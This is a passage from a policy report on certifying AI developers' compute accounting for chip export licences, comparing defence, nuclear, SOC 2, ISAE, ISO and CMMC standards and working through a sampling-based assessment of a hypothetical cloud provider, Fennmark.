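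That arrangement is practical for a company that has never had a government contract, and it would suit a developer that has never run a cluster. Fennmark already runs 10,000 chips, so an assessor can test its controls in use. Testing them would take much longer than the 24 hours GSA estimates a respondent needs for the form.

### Defence contractors' systems after award

Defence contractors have to maintain an acceptable system after they win the contract. The clause *252.242-7006 Accounting System Administration* (DFARS, 2025), from the defence supplement to the federal purchasing rules, sets 18 criteria. Since 16 March 2026 contracting officers have used a replacement clause, 252.242-7999, with the same criteria, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026). (The Department of War is the renamed Defense Department.)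 Five of the 18 have no direct counterpart on SF 1408, and all five translate easily:

- **Sound control environment and structure:** the people who keep Fennmark's records do not report to its sales team.
- **Reconciliation of subsidiary ledgers:** the logs of individual clusters add up to the central record.
- **Approval of adjusting entries:** each correction has a reason and a named approver.
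- **Management reviews or internal audits:** somebody outside the operations team tests the records regularly.
- **Billings that match the accounts:** invoices agree with logged chip-hours, for the month and cumulatively.

The clause also usefully defines failure as a "material weakness", a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent a material misstatement, or detect and correct it in time. The government does not have to find an actual misstatement. For example, Fennmark has a material weakness if it cannot add a reseller's customers to their parent group's total, even if no reseller currently serves a restricted company.

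A contractor has 30 days to respond to an initial finding. After a final finding, it has 45 days to fix the weakness or submit an acceptable plan for doing so. On contracts that include a further clause, the Department of War then withholds 5% of interim payments for a weakness in one system, and at most 10% if several systems have weaknesses. On a $10 million bill, a weakness in one system would delay $500,000 of the payment, or $200,000 once the contractor was carrying out an accepted plan. If the contractor reports that it has fixed the problem and the contracting officer doesn't reach a decision within 90 days, the officer must cut the withholding by at least half.

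A licensing authority could copy the written findings and deadlines, but it has no payments to withhold. The deadlines are also too long for a customer that is already over its limit. A contractor gets 75 days to respond and then act, and in that time 758 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of Fennmark's large training run.

A related clause on materials is closer to a chip register because it covers physical stock. Contractors must periodically compare recorded quantities with physical ones, part by part, with a goal of 95% accuracy. Those below the goal must show that the errors do no material harm and that fixing them would cost too much. The structure is sensible, but a 95% goal is far too low for chips, since 5% of Fennmark's chips is 500.

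The same clause permits a "loan/pay-back technique", in which one contract temporarily borrows a part from another and the cost stays with the lender. Allowing this in compute accounting would be a mistake. If Fennmark's researchers lent Heron 400 chips for a week and the hours stayed under the researchers' project, the accounts would not show 67,200 chip-hours of restricted use.

### Accounting plans in nuclear licensing

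In the United States, a company that wants a license to hold certain types of plutonium or enriched uranium must fully describe in its application how it will control and account for the material. Under 10 CFR 70.22(b), it must also show that its plan meets the requirements of part 74. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the plan before the company may hold the material. The requirements come in three categories and get stricter as the material becomes more useful for a weapon. A similar scale for compute could depend on how many chips an applicant has and how close its restricted customers are to their limit.

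NRC's *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Fundamental Nuclear Material Control Plan*, revised in 2022, is the guide for the middle category. The plan has to show that the plant will know how much material it has and where, investigate any sign of loss, quickly determine whether a significant loss really happened, and supply information to help recover what is missing. In a review plan that also covers fuel plants using plutonium, the NRC lists what the reviewer examines:

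- management structure, staff qualifications and training
- measurements and the control of measurement quality
- physical inventory and accounting
- shipping and receiving
- scrap and human error
- independent assessments and responsibility for custody

Most of these have an obvious match at Fennmark. Scrap, for instance, would cover failed chips on their way to a recycler.

The reviewer must find that the plan gives "reasonable assurance" of meeting the rules. The NRC tells its reviewers not to treat the acceptance criteria as rigid, because a strong feature in one part of the system can compensate for a weaker one elsewhere. At Fennmark, a physically separate cluster for Heron could make up for mediocre job logs. But two reviewers may disagree about which strengths compensate for which weaknesses.

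Once the NRC approves the plan, its contents become a condition of the licence, and inspectors can check whether the company follows them. An annex holds supplementary material such as blank forms and sample calculations. The annex is not binding, and the company can change procedures in it without approval if the changes don't weaken the plan's commitments. Fennmark could do the same, putting its counting rules and customer limits in the plan and its scheduler commands in the annex.

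The NRC is more specific about error. A plant in the middle category must take a full physical inventory at least every nine months. The standard error of the difference between the books and the count must be below 0.125% of the active inventory, which is roughly the material the plant handled in the period. For Fennmark's 7.2 million chip-hours a month, the limit would be 9,000 chip-hours. Its actual error of 83,700 is more than nine times as large.

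The plant must investigate any difference above three standard errors. The NRC describes this as equivalent to a test that has a 90% chance of detecting a 0.4% discrepancy and a 5% false alarm rate. But if errors are normally distributed and as large as the rule allows, an alarm at three standard errors would catch a 0.4% discrepancy only about 58% of the time, though with far fewer false alarms than 5%. Anyone borrowing the rule for compute should choose the chance of detection first, then calculate the alarm limit from it.

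The strongest part of the nuclear model is its protection against dishonest staff, which SF 1408 hardly covers. The plan must enable the plant to detect falsified records that could conceal diversion, whether one employee in any position falsified them or two did so together. The manager in charge of accounting must be independent of production. Enrichment plants must also identify every credible way staff could produce material without authorisation, and have monitoring that would detect each in time. Fennmark could do this for compute by listing the ways to run a job for an unapproved customer, such as raising an account limit or borrowing a researcher's account, and naming the control that would detect each.

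The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) reports that the NRC has proposed amending part 70, among others, to speed up the construction of fuel facilities while, the NRC says, maintaining rigorous safety standards. A compute scheme that borrows from these rules should copy the text it wants rather than cite sections that the NRC could renumber or rewrite.

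### SOC 2 and ISAE reports

Many data centres and cloud providers already hire accountants to report on their controls. One such report, SOC 2, follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and only a licensed accounting firm can issue it. Fennmark's management would describe its system and state that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria, and the accountants would give an opinion on whether that is true. The criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA revised the guidance on applying them in 2022. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In practice every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to include the rest.

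Of SOC 2's five categories, processing integrity would be the most useful for compute accounting, because it covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A company can leave this category out and still truthfully tell customers that it has a SOC 2 report.

A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose Fennmark's rules require a second person to approve any change to a customer's chip limit. In a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountants could confirm that the rule was suitable and that Fennmark had put it in place. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, they would sample actual changes and check each one for the second approval.

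Sampling can also miss unapproved changes. If Fennmark made 140 changes in those six months and two had no second approval, a random sample of 25 would miss both about two-thirds of the time. That might be tolerable for a general opinion on security, but one unapproved change could give Heron access to 2,000 chips for a weekend. An assessor should check every change to a restricted customer's limit, which a script can do in minutes.

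The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board has two relevant standards. ISAE 3402 covers controls at a service provider that affect its customers' financial statements, and also has Type 1 and Type 2 reports. SOC 1 is the closest US equivalent. A report on Fennmark could cover the controls that turn chip-hours into invoices. The auditor would have little reason to cover Fennmark's own research, because Fennmark bills nobody for it.

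ISAE 3000, whose current version has applied since December 2015, is much broader. It allows an assurance report on almost any subject other than past financial statements, provided that the assessor has suitable criteria. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different assessors would reach reasonably consistent conclusions in similar circumstances. "Fennmark keeps adequate records of compute use" would fail that test, while "Every chip in a random sample of 38 servers reports the device identifier listed in the register" would be much better.

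An accountant could report on compute accounting under ISAE 3000 today if somebody supplied the criteria. SOC 2 also allows a company to add criteria from outside the AICPA's set. Neither standard defines a compute balance or specifies how large a gap to accept.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. Its current edition dates from 2022, and certificates to the 2013 edition stopped being valid after October 2025. A certification body, not ISO itself, audits the company and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

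The standard lists 93 security controls, including an inventory of equipment, management of access rights, separation of conflicting duties, logging and synchronised clocks. All of these would help protect Fennmark's records. But the company chooses controls based on its own risk assessment, and can leave some out if it explains why. It also defines which sites and activities the certificate covers. An authority that received only the certificate might not notice that it covered Fennmark's head office but not its data centre.

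ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the management of AI systems. It includes a control on documenting the computing resources that an AI system uses, but a company could meet this control by recording that it trains a model on H100s in a particular data centre. The standard does not require the company to record how many chip-hours each customer used or to reconcile the total with capacity. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

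### CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US defence department's scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. It is the clearest precedent for making access depend on a certificate, because a company cannot win a contract without the CMMC status it requires.

CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, companies check themselves against 15 basic requirements each year. Level 2 has 110 requirements, taken from Revision 2 of SP 800-171, a publication by the US standards agency NIST. Depending on the contract, a company at Level 2 either assesses itself or hires an authorised outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and government staff do the assessment. A Level 2 or 3 status lasts three years, but a senior company official must affirm compliance every year.

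The scheme began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly with self-assessments. Under the original timetable, outside Level 2 assessments were to become a general requirement for contracts that need them on 10 November 2026, and the scheme was to apply in full from November 2028.

A company can receive a conditional Level 2 status if it scores at least 88 out of 110, but it must close the remaining gaps within 180 days. It cannot postpone the most important requirements, whatever its score. A compute scheme could do the same. Fennmark might get six months to finish documenting how it divides shared servers, but no extra time to find out who owns its customers.

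Several of the 110 requirements would help an assessor, such as those to trace actions to individual users and keep an inventory of systems. But the requirements apply to the systems that handle the government's information, which at Fennmark might be a few dozen office computers and none of the AI chips.

### What each standard covers

| Standard | Identify chips and users | Segregate uses | Track amounts | Who may assess | What is missing |
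|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF 1408 and DFARS | Contracts, but not machines | **Strong**, for costs | Costs, at least monthly | DCAA for defence contracts; the contracting officer decides | Chips, customers' owners, a comparison with capacity |
| NRC accounting plan | **Strong** for material, by item and location | By area and custodian | **Strong**, with limits on error | NRC staff | Customers, and use over time |
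| SOC 2 | User accounts and equipment | Access controls | Only if the report includes suitable criteria | Licensed US accounting firms | Ultimate parents, counting rules, a compute balance |
| ISAE 3402 | Customers who receive bills | As far as billing requires | Billed use | Qualified assurance practitioners, usually accountants | Internal and unbilled use |
| ISAE 3000 | Depends on the criteria | Depends on the criteria | Depends on the criteria | As for ISAE 3402 | The criteria themselves |
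| ISO/IEC 27001 | Equipment and users within the chosen scope | Networks, duties and access | Events, but not quantities | Certification bodies, preferably accredited | Ultimate parents, counting rules, a compute balance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Computing resources of AI systems | Little | Little | Certification bodies, preferably accredited | Records of each customer's use |
| CMMC Level 2 | Users and systems that handle protected information | Protected information from the rest | Events, but not quantities | The company itself or an authorised assessor | Most AI chips, and all compute totals |

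### Would an existing certificate be enough?

The case for accepting existing certificates is mostly practical. Trained assessors already exist, many large providers have already paid for the reports, and writing a new standard could make developers wait longer for chips. CMMC shows how long a new scheme can take. The defence department published its first version in January 2020, but the certification requirement did not appear in contracts under the current rules until November 2025, even though NIST had already written the underlying security requirements.

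Rules on compute also change faster than standards do. The US government proposed one way of limiting remote customers in January 2025 and adopted a quite different one in November 2026. A committee that started writing a standard for the first might still have been drafting it when the second appeared.

Suppose Fennmark offers the authority a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report on security and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, both covering its main data centre. These would be good evidence that Fennmark is protected against some of the failures described earlier. An administrator who raised Heron's limit on Friday and restored it on Monday would probably have to get round an approval rule and leave a trace in a protected log. Outsiders would find it harder to alter records or crash the monitoring.

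The same documents would contain almost nothing about Heron and Kestrel Data, the two customers that belong to one group in Shenzhen. Both have valid accounts and use only the chips they rent, and no security control has failed. The auditors also would not have noticed that 5% of the month's chip-hours were unexplained, because neither standard requires anyone to add up those hours. If Fennmark rented another 2,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia, it could leave that site outside the scope of both documents. A SOC 2 report can also exclude a subcontractor's controls, as long as it discloses the exclusion.

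An existing certificate is therefore not sufficient, and an authority that accepted one and then stopped checking might be worse off than with no certificate. But the authority doesn't have to wait for the full industry standard that CSET wants from NIST, ISO and the engineers' association IEEE, because the missing part is fairly small. Accountants have a form of report, security auditors have tests for access and logging, and the NRC has a procedure for turning a plan into a licence condition, but none of them has criteria for counting chips and compute and tying both to ultimate parent companies.

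The best interim arrangement would be for the licensing authority to publish those criteria itself and accept reports on them under ISAE 3000 or the US equivalent. The criteria should fix the method and leave numbers such as 12 million TPP to each licence, so that a new threshold wouldn't require a new standard. Assessors could rely on a recent security report for the parts it covers. A standards body could take over once there was some experience of which criteria worked.

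The main drawback is inconsistency between countries. If the United States, the EU and Japan each wrote their own list, Fennmark might have to keep three sets of totals. An authority could reduce this problem by requiring job-level records from which staff can calculate any of the totals, instead of prescribing one report format.

### A minimum list of criteria

The list below is a proposal that combines the government's contract survey, the nuclear plans and the security standards with the compute balance, which none of them contains in this form.

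1. **Scope.** The applicant lists every site and rented cluster where it or a company in its group controls AI chips. It can't leave one out because another company owns the building.
2. **Chips.** The register gives each owned chip's serial number, location and history. A surprise physical count of randomly chosen servers finds no difference that the applicant can't explain with documents.
3. **Customers.** Each file names the customer's owners, controllers and ultimate parent, with the date of the last check. The system adds up the access of all customers in a group, including those that come through resellers.
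4. **Jobs.** Every job has a customer, a project and a purpose that someone approved before it started. The scheduler rejects jobs without them.
5. **Separation.** Staff can total permitted and restricted uses separately. Where the licence limits access, a technical limit enforces it, and the assessor tests this by requesting one chip too many.
6. **Counting rules.** A written document fixes the units, the treatment of failed and repeated work, and the method for dividing shared servers. The applicant doesn't change it during a reporting period.
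7. **Balance.** The applicant compares recorded use with capacity as often as the licence condition requires. Restricted use, unaccounted compute and an allowance for error together stay below the limit.
8. **Corrections.** The original entry survives, and a second person approves the change.
9. **Falsification.** The applicant lists the credible ways to hide a customer or a job, and shows which control would detect each. No single employee can defeat those controls, and at large sites no two employees can.
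10. **Protection of records.** Access controls, synchronised clocks and outside copies of hashes protect the logs. A SOC 2 Type 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate counts as evidence if it covers the same systems and is recent.
11. **Operation.** The controls have worked for at least three months. An applicant with no chips yet can pass on design alone, but only with a date for a follow-on review.

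Three months gives the assessor three monthly balances and about 90 daily ones, enough to show whether the gap varies as Fennmark's error estimates predict. A full year would be better evidence, but an applicant with an urgent order would have a strong incentive to buy its chips from a seller that asks fewer questions.

Fennmark would not pass yet. It fails the criterion on customers because its customer file lists Heron and Kestrel as unrelated. It also fails on the balance, even if the assessor counts only Heron's 400 chips. Adding the 500 unexplained chips and the 191-chip allowance for error gives 1,091, which is over the limit of 757. Neither failure should qualify for a conditional pass, since either could hide a breach of the main licence condition. If Fennmark's only fault were that it had no written method for dividing shared servers, and no restricted company used those servers,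 the authority could reasonably grant the licence and give Fennmark six months to write the method down.

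## Assessing a developer before the licence is granted

An assessor who compared Fennmark's paperwork with those criteria could easily pass Fennmark by mistake. The files on Heron and Kestrel would look complete until somebody asked which chips the whole Shenzhen group can use. The assessor should therefore ask questions that the applicant can't prepare for, after the applicant has committed itself in writing to what its system does.

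The proposed sequence below would take about four months for a company that already runs chips, mainly because the assessor needs three months of records made under the current controls.

### Claims, documents and walkthroughs

Fennmark begins by signing a list of claims, such as "Restricted companies have access to no more than 400 H100s at our sites." The list gives the dates it covers and names every site, rented cluster and group company. The assessor compares the list with outside evidence such as customs records, leases and electricity contracts. A missing site is more serious than a wrong figure, because the assessor would not examine that site in any later step.

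Fennmark then opens its records to the assessor:

- the full chip register and customer file
- counting rules, network diagrams and scheduler settings
- three months of job logs, balances and corrections
- the list of ways to hide a job, with the control that would detect each
- earlier audit reports, including unfavourable ones

The assessor should insist on complete files, because a developer that picks extracts controls what the assessor can find. Hashing every file on the first day lets the assessor detect whether the developer later replaces one.

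Interviews work best when employees show the assessor how they do their work. A manager will say yes when asked whether the developer checks who owns its customers, but watching an employee add a new customer may reveal that the system has no field for a parent company two levels up. The assessor should also ask repair technicians and night-shift administrators, without their managers present, what they do when the scheduler is down or a customer needs chips by midnight. If their answers differ from the written procedure, the assessor knows which records to check.

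### Tracing jobs and sampling records

The assessor traces some jobs forward, from the customer's request to the log entry and the invoice, to find work that Fennmark recorded wrongly or not at all. It traces others backward, from the log entry to the request, to find entries with a false customer or no approval. The number of records it needs depends on the error rate it wants to detect:

> Chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of records)

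If 1% of a developer's records are wrong, an assessor who checks 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 5% are wrong, checking 59 is enough. The length of the log makes little difference. At the 1% error rate, the assessor needs to check 299 records from a log of a million jobs and about 258 from a log of 1,000.

The assessor also has to decide in advance how many errors it will accept. The table gives the sample needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a given level:

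| Errors found | To show that fewer than 1% are wrong | To show that fewer than 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 59 |
| One | 473 | 93 |
| Two | 628 | 124 |

An assessor who starts with 299 records, finds an error and keeps adding records until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad systems. The figures also hold only if the assessor recognises every wrong record. If the assessor would miss one in five forged approvals, the sample must be 373 records instead of 299.

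An assessor who picks jobs at random will check too few of the large ones. Suppose Fennmark's monthly log has 20,000 jobs totalling 5.76 million chip-hours, and 100 of them account for 4 million. One large job of 57,600 chip-hours, equal to 80 chips running all month, is logged under the wrong customer. A random sample of 299 jobs has only a 1.5% chance of including it.

The assessor can instead number every chip-hour from 1 to 5,760,000, pick 299 numbers at random, and check the job each falls in. The false entry covers 1% of the chip-hours, so the chance of catching it rises to 95%. Financial auditors sample dollars in the same way to make sure they look at the biggest invoices. This method may also save work, because several picks will land on the same large job.

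The right sample size, like the tolerable gap in the balance, depends on how close restricted companies are to their limit. If they have 400 H100s, false entries would have to cover 4.5% of the month's recorded use to put them over the limit, and a sample of 66 would probably reveal this. If they have 700, false entries covering 0.7% would be enough, and the assessor would need a sample of 412. Hiding 758 chips for a single day takes only 0.3% of the month's recorded use, and detecting it would require a sample of about 950.

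Because some records are too important to sample, the assessor should check every job for a known restricted customer and look up the owners of every customer with more than a few dozen chips.

To look for unlogged jobs, which cannot be found by sampling the log, the assessor reads a serial number off a machine, chooses a random minute, and checks the telemetry to see whether the chip was busy. If it was, Fennmark has to show which logged job was running. If unlogged work took up 5% of chip time, 59 such checks would have a 95% chance of finding some of it.

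### Unannounced queries and test jobs

Asking Fennmark's staff to "list every use by this parent company last month" would expose its main fault. Before asking, the assessor looks up the Shenzhen group's subsidiaries in company registries. The staff then have four hours to answer while the assessor watches them search. They find Heron's 400 chips but miss Kestrel's 400. The assessor should also ask about a group with no subsidiaries among the customers, to see whether the staff can establish that there was no use.

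Assessors can also learn from how long an answer takes. If staff need three days to say who used a particular chip on 12 February, they are probably assembling the record by hand, and the authority could not rely on the system in an urgent inquiry.

The assessor can also rent chips under the name of an ordinary customer, run test jobs of known size, and compare them with Fennmark's log. Some jobs should crash and restart, some should come through a reseller, and one should ask for more chips than its account allows. If the system loses or mislabels one job in ten, running 29 test jobs gives the assessor a 95% chance of catching at least one error. If each job uses 64 chips for two hours, all 29 would cost about $9,300 at Fennmark's price.

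The assessor can usefully test Fennmark's customer checks by submitting a false application from a restricted company, but needs the authority's permission and should withdraw the application before Fennmark supplies any chips. One senior officer at Fennmark should know about the tests, so that security staff don't mistake the assessor for an intruder.

Test jobs reveal faults in routine recording, but they are much less likely to reveal deliberate concealment, since an administrator who hides one customer's work would have no reason to hide the assessor's. To test for concealment, the assessor can ask an administrator to try to run an unlogged job on ten chips, then check whether anyone else at Fennmark notices.

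### Closing the balance and grading the findings

The assessor picks one of the three months and independently calculates its compute balance from the original data. Fennmark has already closed its accounts for that month, so any later change should appear as a correction.

The balance test described earlier misses hours that Fennmark recorded under the wrong customer, but the sample can put a ceiling on these. If 299 picks weighted by chip-hours turn up no false entries, the assessor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of recorded use is false, or 80 chips at Fennmark. The fuller test is:

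> Restricted use + unaccounted compute + allowance for measurement error + allowance for false entries ≤ 757

This is cautious, because the worst cases are unlikely to all occur together and most false entries would not involve restricted customers. But an applicant can reduce each allowance by measuring better or using a larger sample.

Three grades should be enough for the findings:

| Grade | Meaning | Effect on the result |
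|---|---|---|
| Critical | The fault could hide a breach of a licence condition, or somebody falsified records | Fail |
| Major | A control failed, but another control limited the effect | Conditional pass, with a deadline |
| Minor | The fault had no effect on any total | Pass, with a correction to make |

Each finding should give the criterion, the evidence and, where possible, the effect measured in chips. Fennmark should see the draft and be able to correct factual errors, but not negotiate the grades. Several major findings can add up to a critical one. For example, weak ownership checks may be tolerable if account limits are tight, but not if a single administrator can also change those limits.

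### When the applicant doesn't have the chips yet

Fennmark wants a licence for 20 of Nvidia's GB300 racks (1,440 chips), but it can't show how its compute accounting system runs on hardware it doesn't own. The authority can accept a test of the design, a test on other chips, or a trial on a small first delivery.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
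| Design alone | The controls would work if staff followed them | Whether staff follow them, and how large the gap is | A few weeks |
| Operation on existing chips | The controls worked, and with how much error | Faults specific to the new hardware | Three months |
| Operation on rented chips | Customer checks, job records and separation worked | The chip register, repairs and power readings, which the provider handles | Three months; about $350,000 for 64 chips at Fennmark's price |
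| Small first delivery | The whole system works on the new hardware | Whether it works at full scale | One to three months after delivery |

A design test is the only option for a company with no chips and no money to rent them, but it is weak evidence. Fennmark's design would look good because it has a customer file, a parent field and account limits, and the unexplained 5% of capacity would not exist yet.

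Testing on existing chips is much better, though it can miss a fault that appears only with new ones. Fennmark's scheduler limits Heron to 400 chips, which provide 6.3 million TPP if they are H100s. If Fennmark added the GB300 racks and kept the same limit, Heron could reserve 400 of the new chips, which provide nearly 22 million TPP. That would put Heron far over the threshold even though every control had worked as tested.

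A first delivery would expose this, but some chips would already be abroad. The authority can limit the risk by keeping the delivery small enough that restricted companies would stay under the threshold even if they took all of it. Heron's 400 H100s leave it 5.7 million TPP below the threshold. One rack would add about 3.9 million, but two would add 7.8 million and exceed the limit. Staff are also likely to be unusually careful during a trial, and 72 chips are easier to watch than 1,440.

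The best combination for Fennmark is a full test on its existing chips, followed by a short trial on one rack. A new developer could pass a design test, rent chips for three months, and then receive a small first delivery. This is slow, but if the authority skipped the rental period, it would be relying on a company with no record of running any system.

### Who can do the work

Among possible assessors, government staff have the strongest claim to independence and may have intelligence about who really owns a customer. But they are less likely to know how to read scheduler settings, and they can't enter a foreign data centre without consent. Accounting firms know how to sample records and already have professional rules on independence, but few of their staff have run a cluster. Technical auditors can quickly spot a misconfigured log, but their firms tend to be small and may hope to sell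 other services to the companies they assess.

A mixed team seems best. An accounting firm could sign the report and subcontract the technical work to specialists, while government staff check who owns the largest customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks all the necessary skills.

The nearest precedent is at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia that runs a supercomputer on licensed US chips. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) reports that the controls there come directly from the conditions of the BIS export licence. The university adapted a review committee that had existed since 2009. Alvarez & Marsal is the site's third-party security consultant, a role the Commerce Department approved, and it discloses that this gives it an interest in its proposal to make such oversight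 a regular part of large AI deployments.

Alvarez & Marsal list six groups of controls, including inventories by serial number and approval of each project. None of them compares recorded use with capacity, so even this precedent isn't certification of compute accounting.

The same paper estimates that a typical large programme starting from scratch needs 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified production at scale, and that this adds a single-digit percentage to the total cost of ownership. For a $200 million cluster, that could mean $2 million to $18 million. The estimate covers both building and checking the controls, and comes from a firm that sells such work.

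Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The consultancy considers the binding constraint to be a shortage of people who understand export compliance, AI security, cloud systems and regulators. If each assessment took six people three months, 100 applications a year would need 150 full-time assessors. An authority could reduce the load by using the full procedure only for large applicants and those close to a limit.

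### What the 2026 audit rules cover

Several US measures from 2026 give outside auditors a formal role at AI companies. None of them requires an audit of compute records.

Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, they must hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with duties on catastrophic risk and assess their internal controls. A developer needs a compute total to know whether the requirement applies, but the Act doesn't list that total as something to audit. Fennmark's training run, at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP,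 is less than a tenth of the threshold.

California has regulated AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills together in September. SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An assessment for a federal export licence would not normally qualify. The state says that registration is not an endorsement.

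The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers of controls and audits. In one layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The controls concern model behaviour, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

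Brundage and colleagues come closest to covering compute. They include "compute allocation" among the non-public information that auditors of frontier AI companies should be able to see. Their subject is safety and security, so auditors would use compute allocation as evidence about those rather than certify it separately.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit supports. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception, but the researchers don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet. The assessment described here would roughly match AAL-2. The certificate should make that clear, so that nobody takes it for proof that Fennmark is honest.

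### Payment, access and liability

An assessor that depends on the applicant for income has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois General Assembly prohibits the assessor and the applicant from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. These rules are necessary but do not address repeat business. If an assessor charges Fennmark $400,000 a year and hopes to keep the work for five years, an unfavourable report could cost the assessor up to $2 million.

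The authority could remove much of that pressure by choosing the assessor from an approved list and setting the fee, which applicants would pay into a fund. But a fixed fee gives assessors a reason to do as little work as possible, so the authority should repeat some of their checks. If an assessor got one check in ten wrong, repeating 30 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

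California bars registered auditors from evaluating systems that they materially designed or operated. A similar rule would matter for compute accounting because companies hire the same few people who can assess a system to build one. Alvarez & Marsal want independent assurance providers to take part from design through operation. That could catch faults early, but the firm that designs Fennmark's job log shouldn't also certify it. California also keeps individuals off an audit if, within the past 12 months, they had a major role in its subject as an employee of the company.

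The assessor's access to records needs to be in the contract before work starts. Fennmark's customers may have privacy or data-residency rights that prevent it from showing their records to a foreign assessor. If Fennmark refuses a request, or the law forbids disclosure, the report should describe what the assessor couldn't see and how many chips the missing records could conceal. Under the California law, auditors must disclose such gaps.

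Liability is harder to settle. If assessors had to pay for every later diversion, few would accept the work, and the rest would write reports too hedged to be useful. If they had no liability, a careless assessor would lose little. A reasonable compromise would hold assessors liable for negligence and knowingly false statements, but not for fraud that the agreed tests would have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

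### Protecting trade secrets

Compute records can reveal a company's plans. A competitor could use a log entry of 6.7 million chip-hours to estimate how much computation went into Fennmark's next model, and could use the customer file to find companies to approach.

On-site review is the simplest protection. The Illinois General Assembly lets developers require auditors to work on the premises, and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. For compute accounting, Fennmark could set up a room of offline computers holding a full copy of the logs, where the assessor would run its own searches. Most of the assessor's team would see codes instead of customer names, and only those checking ownership would have the key. Nobody would normally need prompts or source code, and any re-run that needs model weights could run on Fennmark's machines.

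Restrictions that stop an assessor from keeping notes can make it impossible to check later how it reached its conclusion. California requires registered auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years. Fennmark could store the evidence in a sealed archive on site while the assessor keeps a hash of it. Fennmark's lawyers may review the assessor's notes for trade secrets before the notes leave the room, but disputes over a deletion should go to the authority.

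Different readers also need different reports. The authority should receive the full version, with names and numbers. State officials receive a redacted copy under the Illinois Act, but that would not work for a licence because the authority most needs the customers' names. Fennmark's chip supplier could receive the result for each criterion and the total access of restricted companies. A public summary could give the scope, the level of assurance and the result, without figures that would let a competitor work out the size of a training run.

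### A decision on Fennmark

Fennmark fails its first assessment in July because its staff miss Kestrel and its balance is over the limit, both of which are critical faults. Adding Kestrel's 400 chips and 80 for possible false entries raises the total from 1,091 to 1,571, more than twice the limit. The assessor also reports the Shenzhen group's 800 chips to the authority, which must decide separately whether anyone broke the law.

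Fennmark then puts both customers under a single limit of 500 H100s. It discovers that engineers had been starting tests outside the scheduler, and blocks them from doing so. It also calibrates its job times and measures overhead properly, which roughly halves the combined error. In November, after three months under the new controls, the assessor returns:

| Test | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
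| Query on the Shenzhen group | Staff found both customers in 20 minutes | No fault |
| 299 records weighted by chip-hours | No false entries | No fault |
| 29 test jobs | All in the log, with hours correct to within 1% | No fault |
| Request for a 501st chip | Scheduler rejected it | No fault |
| Compute balance | 500 + 60 + 99 + 84 = 743 chips, below 757 | No fault |
| Corrections | 3 of 41 had no second approval; none involved restricted customers | Major |
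| Readiness for GB300 racks | Scheduler limits count chips, not TPP | Major, before delivery |

For periods shorter than a month, the assessor relies on the scheduler limit and its log of changes. The decision reads:

> Fennmark receives a conditional pass. Its system meets the criteria on its 10,000 existing chips, except for the approval of corrections, which Fennmark must fix within 60 days. Fennmark must also set customer limits in TPP before the first GB300 rack enters service. The assessor will test the system on that rack for 30 days before giving an opinion on the other 19 racks.

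The second major finding would be critical if the new chips were already running, since the group could then reserve 500 of them. One rack is still a safe first delivery because the group's 500 H100s provide 7.9 million TPP, and even the whole rack would bring its total to only about 11.8 million.

Fennmark passes the balance test by only 14 chips. If one of the 299 records had been false, the allowance for false entries would have risen from 84 chips to about 130 and the total to about 790, and Fennmark would have failed. Fennmark could widen this margin by lowering the group's limit to 450.

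## Making access to chips and cloud capacity depend on the certificate

Fennmark's conditional pass does not entitle it to any chips. The licensing authority still has to decide what a certificate is worth, and no US rule tells it. It could use one in five ways:

| Use of the certificate | What it means for Fennmark | Fit with US rules |
|---|---|---|
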